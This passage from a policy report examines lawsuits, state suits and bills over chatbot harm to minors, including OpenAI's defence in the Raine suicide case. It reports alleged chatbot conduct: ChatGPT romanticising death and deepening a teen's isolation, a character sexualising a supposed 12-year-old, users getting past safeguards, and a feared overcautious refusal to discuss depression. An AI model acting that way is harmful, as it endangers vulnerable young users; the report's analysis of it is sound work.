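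OpenAI would have to prove that the others were negligent, which limits whom it could blame. Friends usually have no legal duty to act when a teenager seems suicidal, but parents have a duty to look after their child, and a school may have one too. The word "others" therefore lets OpenAI raise the parents' conduct at trial without having publicly accused them. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, a brief summary of the filing, lists comparative fault among the defenses, but OpenAI could be using that defense against Adam alone.

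The parents' own lawsuit contains some of the evidence that could be used against them. They allege that Adam's sessions often ran past 2 a.m., and a defense lawyer would ask who was checking on him. Gizmodo describes another passage, in which Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to show his mother a physical sign of a suicide attempt and she hadn't noticed. ChatGPT allegedly replied "that really sucks" and wrote about the moment "when you want someone to notice". A juror might conclude that his mother missed a warning, or that the chatbot was encouraging him to believe that nobody at home saw him. His parents' lawyers included the exchange, so they evidently expect more jurors to reach the second conclusion.

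The full chats could change this picture. OpenAI gave them to the court under seal and said its response contained "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". According to a December update to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Parents who feared what the chats revealed about their home would probably have wanted more of them sealed, though OpenAI may still find passages that help its defense.

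### What the misuse defense cost and gained

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and said the company "tries to find fault in everyone else", according to Carrier Management (2025). He found it amazing that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." This is a product-liability argument because it treats Adam's conduct as a result of the design.

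Some of the press was just as hostile. PC Gamer found it unbelievable that OpenAI would base any part of its defense on a breach of its terms. Futurism discussed the answer alongside an earlier request by OpenAI's lawyers for a list of people who attended Adam's funeral and for eulogies, photos and videos. The lawyers may have wanted to find witnesses who knew how he had been doing, but such a request makes a company look as if it is investigating the mourners.

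OpenAI's other arguments got a better reception. Bloomberg Law began its report with the referrals to help, and MLex quoted them prominently. Both outlets write for lawyers and businesses, so their readers may already have been more receptive. Still, OpenAI could probably have argued causation and the referrals with much less ridicule if it had left out the terms of use.

OpenAI had a legal reason to plead misuse, because a California defendant that leaves a defense out of its answer risks losing the right to use it later. The plea brought a week or so of bad headlines, but it kept open the option of asking a jury to put part of the fault on Adam. The value of that option depends on how jurors react to a company that blames a dead teenager, and OpenAI's lawyers may decide not to use it.

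OpenAI seems to know the argument is unpopular. On the day it filed the answer, it published a statement offering its sympathies and saying that the family had quoted the chats selectively. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because early filings often omit "many factors and circumstances". Neither statement mentions misuse or the terms of use. Like Character.AI, OpenAI made its arguments about a child's conduct only in court.

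### The state of the Raine case

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raines' case with eleven other suits over ChatGPT and paused all twelve until a single judge could take them over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Companies often prefer to litigate shared questions once, while the family that sued first has the most to lose from waiting. The order also stopped further challenges to the pleadings during the pause, which postponed any early ruling on Section 230 through such a challenge.

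By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, only the strict liability claims would fail. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices make ChatGPT a defective product, an approach that Judge Conway accepted at an early stage in the Character.AI case. It is unclear when a jury will hear the Raines' case.

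Many of the grouped suits concern adults, including some who say ChatGPT made them delusional. In large groups of cases, judges often pick a few for early trials, and the results guide settlements in the rest. If the first trial is about an adult, it could resolve whether ChatGPT is a product and whether Section 230 applies, but lawyers still wouldn't know how a jury would judge a parent.

### The death of Mathias Habib

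One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family sued in San Francisco that October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the suit with the Social Media Victims Law Center, alleges that ChatGPT steered him towards philosophy without being asked, and that he came to see life as nothing but suffering, and death as a way to be free of it.

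According to Focal News's account of the lawsuit, the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT allegedly acted as a philosophy mentor and later romanticized the deaths of ancient thinkers. When he asked in late March whether he should kill himself, it allegedly didn't end the conversation or alert anyone.

The family's lawyers have tried to close off most of the arguments that OpenAI used against the Raines.

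| OpenAI's argument about Adam Raine | What the Habibs' side says about Mathias |
|---|---|
| He was suicidal before he used ChatGPT | He had no history of mental health problems |
| People around him ignored his distress | Police found no family or emotional cause |
| He steered ChatGPT around its safeguards | ChatGPT raised the dark ideas itself |
| He used it without a parent's consent | His father knew he used it and thought it safe |

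The first two rows are claims by one side's lawyers, and a teenager with no recorded problem may still have been unwell. The last row could also help either side. Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, said "We were not worried", which suggests that he allowed his son to use ChatGPT but didn't know the risk. That supports a failure-to-warn claim. But Mathias started using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was 13 at most, so OpenAI may argue that he began below its minimum age with his family's knowledge.

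OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam died and seven months before Mathias did. The company can therefore ask whether the Habibs had turned them on, which it can't ask of the Raines. As companies add more tools for parents, later families will face more questions about why they didn't use them.

It is less clear that closer supervision would have revealed the danger. Charbel Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A parent who glanced at such a chat could easily have taken it for schoolwork, or been pleased by it. Anyone who read the alleged question in late March would have understood it, but it went to ChatGPT, and his parents apparently didn't know about it.

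The group also includes an earlier suit by Cedric Lacey over the death of his 17-year-old son, Amaurie.

### The suits by states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

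The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They vary in how much they emphasize what the company told parents and the dangers to children, including ChatGPT's alleged help with suicide and violence. They say that the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings contribute to a false impression of safety, and that users can easily get around some safeguards. Like the Raines, they argue that flattery and imitated emotion make users dependent. The complaints also cover matters that have little to do with child safety, such as poor tax advice and AI agents that break into computers.

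A state can bring these claims without a bereaved family. The Florida Attorney General sued under the state's consumer protection law and describes the action as "in the public interest". Such laws usually let the state seek penalties and a court order without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. As in Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, no parent is seeking damages, so a parent's lapses at home wouldn't reduce any penalty OpenAI owed for misleading parents in general.

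Parents' conduct can still matter in a more general way, because to prove deception a state normally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable parent would take a 13+ rating as a promise that ChatGPT is safe for a suicidal teenager, especially when, under the terms of use, people rely on it at their own risk. The states could answer that ratings exist so that parents don't have to test every app themselves. A mother who checks the rating before allowing an app is supervising her child, and a misleading rating harms parents like her most.

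OpenAI can more easily bring up parental supervision in response to claims of unfair practice. Under a common test, borrowed from federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. OpenAI could argue that parents can avoid the injury by watching their children or turning on parental controls. That argument failed for Amazon in 2016, when a federal judge held it liable for charges that children had run up in apps without their parents' permission. Parents couldn't reasonably avoid charges they didn't know were possible. The states can make the same point about conversations that parents didn't know were happening, although this will get harder as these cases become better known.

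These suits have drawbacks for families. Penalties normally go to the state, and a broad case about advertising may never establish what happened to any one child. Vague assurances are also hard to prove false. A court might treat a statement that OpenAI cares about safety as opinion, but an age rating is more specific.

The nine state suits will probably produce inconsistent results. A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Unless something changes, nine courts will apply nine different consumer laws to much the same conduct, while one judge in San Francisco handles the private cases. Even if OpenAI wins most of the state suits, a single loss could force it to change ChatGPT nationwide, because running a separate version for one state would be impractical.

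### The suits over children's data

The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent, and of doing too little to find out which users were children. A mother and her two children made a related complaint on October 13, 2026, in a proposed class action in federal court in California. If a judge approves the class, they can sue on behalf of many others. Families can't sue under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, so private cases like this usually rely on other laws.

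Blaming parents is difficult in these cases, as it was when the government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings. If, as alleged, OpenAI never properly asked parents for permission, they had no chance to refuse. OpenAI's better argument is that it didn't know a user was a child, particularly if the child had entered a false age.

OpenAI's own terms may cause it trouble. They require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and in the Raine case OpenAI uses that rule against a teenager who may not have had it. Parents in the data cases can cite the same rule and ask what OpenAI did to obtain their consent before collecting their children's conversations.

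## Laws that rely on parents and laws that put duties on companies

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, but no federal law makes the company ask teenagers' parents for it. The CHATBOT Act, a bill before the US Senate, would add that requirement. Other measures put duties only on companies, which must build safer chatbots or keep minors off some of them. The table sorts the main measures by who must act and who can sue a company.

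| Measure | Who has to act | Who can take the company to court | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act (US bill) | Parents, with tools the company must build | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states | Out of committee, not law |
| SB 243 (California) | Company | People injured by a violation | In force since January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Company | Injured people, states, US attorney general | Introduced in 2025, not law |
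| GUARD Act (US bill) | Company, by excluding minors from AI companions | US attorney general, states | Out of committee, not law |
| AB 1064 (California) | Company, by excluding minors from unsafe companions | State attorney general, harmed children | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| S 9051 (New York) | Company, by excluding minors from companions | State attorney general | Passed the legislature in June 2026 |
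| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Company | Injured people | Covers products released after December 9, 2026 |

On November 30, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them.

### Consent and family accounts

The *CHATBOT Act*, a bill that Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz and two other senators introduced in the U.S. Senate on April 28, 2026, would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account. Before a 13- to 17-year-old opened an account, the company would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent. It would also have to offer that parent a family account, which the parent could decline.

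A family account would let a parent:

- limit the child's time on the chatbot
- turn off rewards, notifications, purchases and messages that the chatbot sends unprompted
- decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child types
- read a full record of the conversations
- get an alert when the child tries to get around the settings

The most protective settings would be the default. If a parent consented but declined the family account, the company would have to lock the teenager's account at those settings, including the strictest time limit. A father who does not want to read his 17-year-old's chats would therefore have a reason to open a family account, which would let him read them, just to loosen the limits.

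The bill might not have helped the 14-year-old boy described at the start, who typed in a false birth year. The company's duties begin only when it knows, or a reasonable person in its position would have known, that a user is a minor, and the bill doesn't require anyone to check ages. The boy's four months of messages about school might prove that the company should have known, but only after he was hurt. If the company had acted on those messages, his mother would have received a notice about an app she had never heard of. That notice could matter more to a family like hers than any of the settings.

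As introduced, the bill also covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told senators on behalf of Common Sense Media that Meta AI was automatically available to every teenager on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Meta could argue that the bill doesn't cover Instagram because providing a chatbot isn't its primary function.

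A family couldn't sue under the CHATBOT Act, but the FTC could seek penalties and a state could seek compensation on behalf of its residents. The act's original text doesn't settle whether a company in an ordinary lawsuit could use a record against a parent who never read it, though the company's lawyer would ask why the parent hadn't.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on August 5. In remarks published with the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz described duties that were missing from the April text. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the child was on a family account, notify the parents. The alerts in the April text covered tampering with the settings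 but not talk of suicide. Under the amended bill, parents who had declined the family account would still not be notified if their child was suicidal.

### Duties on companies

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, doesn't require parents to set anything up. A company running a companion chatbot must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging the user to engage in sexual conduct. The law excludes ordinary voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship with the user, so it probably wouldn't have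 covered Alexa's suggestion about the coin.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. In a death case, actual damages would normally far exceed the minimum. The minimum and the fees matter more to a family whose child suffered a smaller harm, because a lawyer might otherwise turn the case down. The family still has to connect the injury to the violation. For example, they could easily show that an app sent no break reminders, but would have much more trouble showing that a reminder would have changed anything.

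The duty to respond to suicidal users is the strongest part of SB 243 for a child who lies about his age, because it applies even when the company doesn't know he is a child. Whether the law would have required a referral for the 14-year-old depends on whether "hopeless" counts as a suicidal thought.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create product liability claims under federal law. It defines AI systems as products, which would settle for future cases a question that OpenAI and the families are still disputing in San Francisco. A family claiming defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk. In failure-to-warn cases, courts would presume that a danger isn't obvious to a user under 18, so a company would find it harder to argue that a teenager should have seen the risk.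 Parents' supervision isn't part of these tests, but under the bill a company could still argue that something other than its product caused the harm.

Another approach is a general duty of care. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which the Commerce Committee also approved on August 5, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. In IAPP's *US Senate committee approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, Senator Maria Cantwell describes it as a duty on social media platforms. Cruz's list of covered services also includes video games, messaging apps and streaming, but not chatbots. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reports that in 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a package that included an earlier version of KOSA with a duty of care. That version stalled in the House.

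A duty on companies helps families less if only the government can enforce it. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would require "safe design features" in chatbots available to minors. According to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), it would also limit manipulative design and ban advertising to minors through chatbots. But the Senate Commerce Committee removed the bill's private right of action, which would have let people sue over violations. An injured child's family would depend on regulators to enforce the Act, and would still have to bring its own claim for compensation under state law.

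### Keeping minors out

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. A company would have to freeze existing companion accounts until it had verified that each user was an adult, by checking identification or using another reliable method. It could not rely on a typed birth date, or assume that a user is an adult because he shares a device or an internet address with one. The rule on shared devices would cover a teenager who borrows a parent's tablet, but it wouldn't stop him from using a parent's verified account.

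Each violation of the bill could cost up to $250,000. The bill would also make it a crime to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it induces minors to kill or injure themselves. A prosecutor would have to prove that knowledge or recklessness, which is harder than proving negligence. States could sue only to stop violations, and families couldn't sue under the bill.

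The Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill before approving it in April.

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As the committee reported it, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | All AI chatbots | AI companions only |
| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The new version depends heavily on its definition of a companion, which includes a chatbot that simulates a sustained emotional relationship and has conversations "involving emotional disclosures from the user". Character.AI's romantic characters would clearly qualify. ChatGPT might too, if a court accepted that it had behaved with Adam Raine as his parents allege. A company that wanted to keep offering teenagers a homework assistant would have to stop it from acting as a confidant, or check every user's age. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances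 bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups called the bill's language overly broad.

California's AB 1064 would have let minors use only companion chatbots that were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or sexual conduct. It would also have let harmed children sue. No company could have shown that its chatbot was not "foreseeably capable" of harm, because a chatbot that gives a safe answer 9,999 times in 10,000 can still give a dangerous one. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, warning that AB 1064 might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

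Eight months later, New York's legislature unanimously passed an explicit ban on companies offering companion chatbots to minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill still needed the governor's signature.

Bans spare parents the work of supervision but also take away their choice. A mother who thought a companion app was helping her lonely 17-year-old couldn't consent to it under the GUARD Act. The CHATBOT Act would let her decide, but she would have to find out for herself whether the app was helping.

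### The European Union's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether a company installs it on a device or runs it online. It covers products released after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It imposes strict liability for injuries, including medically recognized psychological harm, and companies can't use their terms of service to exclude that liability. Character.AI's argument that a teenager had agreed to a $100 cap on liability would fail under that rule.

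The directive also treats a parent's mistakes differently. A company can pay less if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party also contributed to the harm. When an injured child sues, the parent is a third party. Suppose a boy survives, his pain and suffering are worth $1 million, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to his mother and 10% to him. In California the company would owe him $600,000 of that sum. Under the directive it could owe him $900,000, because only his own 10% could reduce the award. The company might then try to recover some of the money from his mother under national law. If the boy had died and his mother had sued for her own loss, national law would probably decide how much her fault mattered.

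A European family may also have less to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help a parent who has the chat logs but no access to the company's safety tests.

### The dispute over parental tools

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is among the strongest critics of the CHATBOT Act. It argues that families supervise in different ways and that Congress would impose one "highly invasive model" on all of them. It also objects that the bill treats a high school senior much like an elementary school student.

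The parents of a teenager could decline the family account, but the locked default settings would put pressure on them to accept it. The objection is weaker for young children, since few parents would expect them to talk to a chatbot in private. Even so, EFF points out that parents of a child under 13 would have no alternative to the family account.

EFF also warns that a permanent archive of teenagers' conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil cases. Many chatbots already save conversations, so the archive would often exist without the law, but the bill would guarantee parents access to it. This could be dangerous for a teenager who tells a chatbot that a parent hits her, since the April text has no exception for such conversations. An alert about suicidal messages, like the one in the August version, would protect more of a child's privacy than a full transcript.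 But it would not show a slow withdrawal from friends, which a parent might notice by reading the conversations for several weeks.

Age checks are harder to defend. The bill states that companies needn't verify ages, but EFF argues that they will do so anyway to avoid liability for users they should have known were minors. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* also treats age verification as a practical requirement for access. The sponsors can't easily avoid this problem, because keeping out the boy with the false birth year would require adults to prove their age too.

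*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a way around this problem. Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. A parent would once mark a phone or computer as belonging to a child, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark. Adults would not have to show identification. But the system is optional, so it would work only for families who know about it and only on devices they have marked. The 14-year-old's mother, for example, could have marked his phone but not a friend's laptop.

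ITIF argues that solutions to many concerns about children and chatbots "should start with parents", because parental controls can fit different families better than a ban. It calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but right to emphasize parents. ITIF also places a demand on companies, since it wants policymakers to address conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts. It opposes universal age checks, bans for minors, content restrictions and rules on time limits, and thinks lawmakers shouldn't scapegoat sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. The families' lawsuits give reason to doubt that last point, since they allege that constant agreement helped draw the children away from other people.

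In the main reply to ITIF, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge, and that companies can quietly drop voluntary protections. It wants Congress to require developers, and the companies that deploy their models, to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. This duty would also cover small companion apps that parents have never heard of. Companies would also have to test their chatbots for child safety and publish the results.

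Critics of a duty of care usually object that nobody knows in advance what it requires. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said KOSA lets the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). A chatbot company unsure of its duty might refuse to discuss depression at all, which would leave some teenagers with nobody to ask. Published tests would make the duty more concrete, because a company could compare its results with its competitors', but a court would still have to decide what results were good enough.

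EFF would rather rely on existing laws against deceptive products and misuse of children's data, and wait for the results of an FTC inquiry into how AI companies protect minors. That would avoid a badly designed mandate. But this approach mostly means acting after a company has misled someone, and a chatbot can harm a child without any false advertising.

Support for the two approaches can overlap. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters. A group can reasonably want parents to have better tools and also want companies to owe a duty to children whose parents never use those tools.

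### Whether blame shaped the bills

If lawmakers had accepted that parents are mainly at fault, they would probably have said so when explaining their bills. The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act are good tests of this because the first bans a product and the second relies on parents.

The GUARD Act's findings attribute the harm to the product. According to them, AI companions "can manipulate emotions" and exploit the vulnerabilities of minors, and their wide availability exposes children to grooming, addiction and self-harm. They don't mention parents, as a cause or as a remedy. The committee replaced "chatbots" with "companions" throughout the findings but changed little else.

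Hawley, the bill's main sponsor, chaired the September 2025 hearing at which Garcia and A.F. testified. At the hearing, Torney blamed designs that keep users engaged and, without criticizing parents, said that only 37% of those whose teenagers used AI knew about it. Hawley introduced the bill six weeks later with affected parents present, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Parents also watched the committee approve it on April 30, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

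The six-week gap proves little by itself, but Hawley's own explanation is better evidence. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that he told the committee the bill was a response to cases of children groomed and driven to suicide by AI companions. The bill's ban on chatbots posing as licensed psychotherapists also matches Garcia's allegation that a character had done so. But psychologists had already complained to federal regulators about such characters, so the ban could have come from their complaints.

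Hawley also seems to have held this view before the families came forward. In June 2023, eight months before Sewell Setzer died, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection. A committee chair also has a large say in who testifies. The families probably didn't persuade Hawley that companies were to blame. They seem more likely to have affected what the bill prohibited and how many colleagues supported it. Few senators would want to vote no in front of those parents, and the vote was 22–0 despite what Hawley, in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry."

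The CHATBOT Act has no findings, but its sponsors described the problem in public. *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use*, from Senator Curtis's office, blames inappropriate content and addictive features, and criticizes companies for using rewards, notifications and targeted advertising to keep teenagers engaged. The committee's announcement promises to put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge". The sponsors therefore blamed companies' products, as the product-liability framing does, but proposed parental control as the remedy, as the parental-responsibility framing does. They presented parents as lacking control because of companies rather than failing to use it.

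The chatbot cases can't fully explain that remedy either, because Schatz had already sponsored a bill in 2023 requiring parental consent for teenagers on social media. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that a parents' rally in May 2026 led Cruz to promise a committee vote. That may explain why the committee acted in August, but Cruz and Schatz had introduced their bill before the rally. The new duties on suicide appeared between April and August, while parents were campaigning and senators were negotiating over several overlapping bills. It is unclear which of these produced them.

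California Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day. When he announced his decision on SB 243 and other child safety bills, he said that technology without guardrails could exploit and endanger children, and that companies needed limits and accountability. In his veto of AB 1064, he supported the bill's aim but argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely. He didn't blame parents in either statement. Garcia had campaigned for SB 243, while technology trade groups had lobbied against AB 1064. Blaming companies would have given him as much reason to sign AB 1064 as SB 243, so the breadth of AB 1064's restrictions seems to have mattered more, though the lobbying may have influenced how broad he thought they were.

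### Bills that combine both approaches

Several bills rely on parents and also put duties on companies. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a proposal that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. Cantwell praised KOSA for both its duty of care and the tools it would give parents.

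Lawmakers who combine the approaches still have to decide who gets the final say. During the August committee meeting, Cruz argued that parents should be able to let a chatbot remember their child's conversations for longer, because this could make it more useful for learning a language. Cantwell replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children. Parents probably can't judge whether storing six months of what a child has confided will make it harder for the child to stop using the chatbot, even though they can judge whether the child's Spanish is improving. That is a reason to let parents adjust the setting within a legal limit that applies to everyone.

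### Federal override of state laws

In the United States, the laws already in force are mainly state laws, and Congress could override some of them, which is called pre-emption. The CHATBOT Act as introduced would still let states give children greater protection, and the GUARD Act would preserve state laws at least as protective as its own rules. SB 243's right to sue would probably survive under either bill.

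Other proposals go much further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A few days later, the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing KOSA, federal age verification and a law on digital replicas, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

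The House passed its own package of child safety bills on June 29. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate left the package's future unclear. House Republicans had advanced an earlier version that included the SAFE BOTs Act, according to Axios. That bill would make chatbots disclose that they are AI, advise children to take a break after three hours and stop posing as licensed professionals. These rules resemble parts of SB 243, so a family's legal position would depend largely on whether the federal version also let families sue.

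ITIF argues for a national approach because companies face a confusing patchwork, with nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced by August 2026. Complying with many different laws is costly, especially for a small company. But a single rule could be weaker than the best state laws, and companies have an interest in weakening it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have also tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants would leave out the chatbots that most children use.

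The wording of any override could determine whether families already in court can continue their cases. If Congress cancelled only statutes written for AI, such as SB 243, and left ordinary negligence and product liability law alone, the Raines' main claims would continue. If the override also covered ordinary lawsuits over what a chatbot did, a family might lose the chance to put its case to a jury. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to, and PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes them as filling a gap that Congress had left.

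## What companies changed after incidents

Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all began adding protections for teenagers before any of these laws took effect. Some work automatically, while others require a parent to set them up or a child to cooperate. A company can blame parents who don't use a parental control, but it has few others to blame when an automatic protection fails.

### Character.AI

Character.AI started with notices that a child could ignore and ended by closing its main feature to minors.

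| Date | Change | What came before | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Notice after an hour of use, clearer reminder that characters aren't real | Garcia's lawsuit, the same week | The child, by heeding them |
| December 2024 | More cautious model for under-18s | The Texas families' lawsuit, three days earlier | The company, if it knows the child's age |
| March 2025 | Weekly report for parents | The company's promise of parental controls in December | The child, by inviting a parent, who then has to read the report |
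| November 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | The Senate hearing in September, the GUARD Act in October | The company, if it knows the child's age |

The weekly report listed how long a teenager spent on the app and which characters he talked to most, but it did not include the messages. The 14-year-old's mother would have learned most of what she needed to know from seeing the same girlfriend character at the top of the list every week. But she would have received the report only if her son had given the company her email address.

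The ban took full effect on November 25, 2025. For a few weeks before that, the company limited teenagers' chats to two hours a day or less. The ban requires nothing from parents, but it depends on the company recognizing minors, which the states say it did badly.

Filtering single messages is a weaker protection because it leaves the child talking to the same character. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a sexual exchange, reported in a bankruptcy filing, between a researcher posing as a 12-year-old and a character who said he was 21. After the app filtered one message, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat.

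In December 2026, the ban was still the company's own policy, and the app was about to change hands.

### Meta

Meta made its main changes after an internal rule became public. On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that the company's standards allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples allowing such conversations mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

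This disclosure is unusually strong evidence against blaming parents. Amazon could call Alexa's suggestion about the coin an error, but Meta's staff had approved this kind of reply in writing beforehand. A child who received one wasn't misusing the product, and no parent could have known about the rule.

About two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and not to have romantic conversations with them. It also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. Those measures relied on the company, while the controls it announced in October 2025 would rely on parents to turn off private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics their child discussed. In January 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta said it would withdraw its AI characters from teenagers until it had a new version,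 though teenagers could still use its general assistant.

That August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those for AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. The same month, Meta settled claims that it had designed the two platforms to addict children, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of them, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

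### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its changes in stages, and nearly every stage followed a lawsuit or some other public pressure.

| Date | Change | What came before | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts about self-harm | The Raines' lawsuit in August, the Senate hearing in September | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts |
| January 20, 2026 | Age prediction | Seven more lawsuits in late 2025 | The company |
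| July 16, 2026 | More frequent break reminders | Florida's lawsuit in June | The teenager, by taking the break |
| July 16, 2026 | Notice to parents when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence | Florida's lawsuit in June | The parent, by linking accounts beforehand |
| August 18, 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, a mode with extra protections | A Senate committee's approval of the CHATBOT Act | The company |
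| August 18, 2026 | Alerts about eating disorders | A Senate committee's approval of the CHATBOT Act | The parent, by linking accounts beforehand |

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains how a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts. Either one sends an invitation, and the other has to accept. The teenager's account then gets stricter content settings, which only the parent can turn off. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or stop it from remembering earlier conversations. If the teenager unlinks the account, the parent gets a notice.

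Software looks for signs that a teenager might harm themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers examines what it finds. If the reviewers see acute distress, they alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The alert doesn't include a transcript, and TechRepublic notes that parents can't read chats through the parental controls at all. A parent who doesn't look at the teenager's screen could learn from the system that the teenager was suicidal only through this alert.

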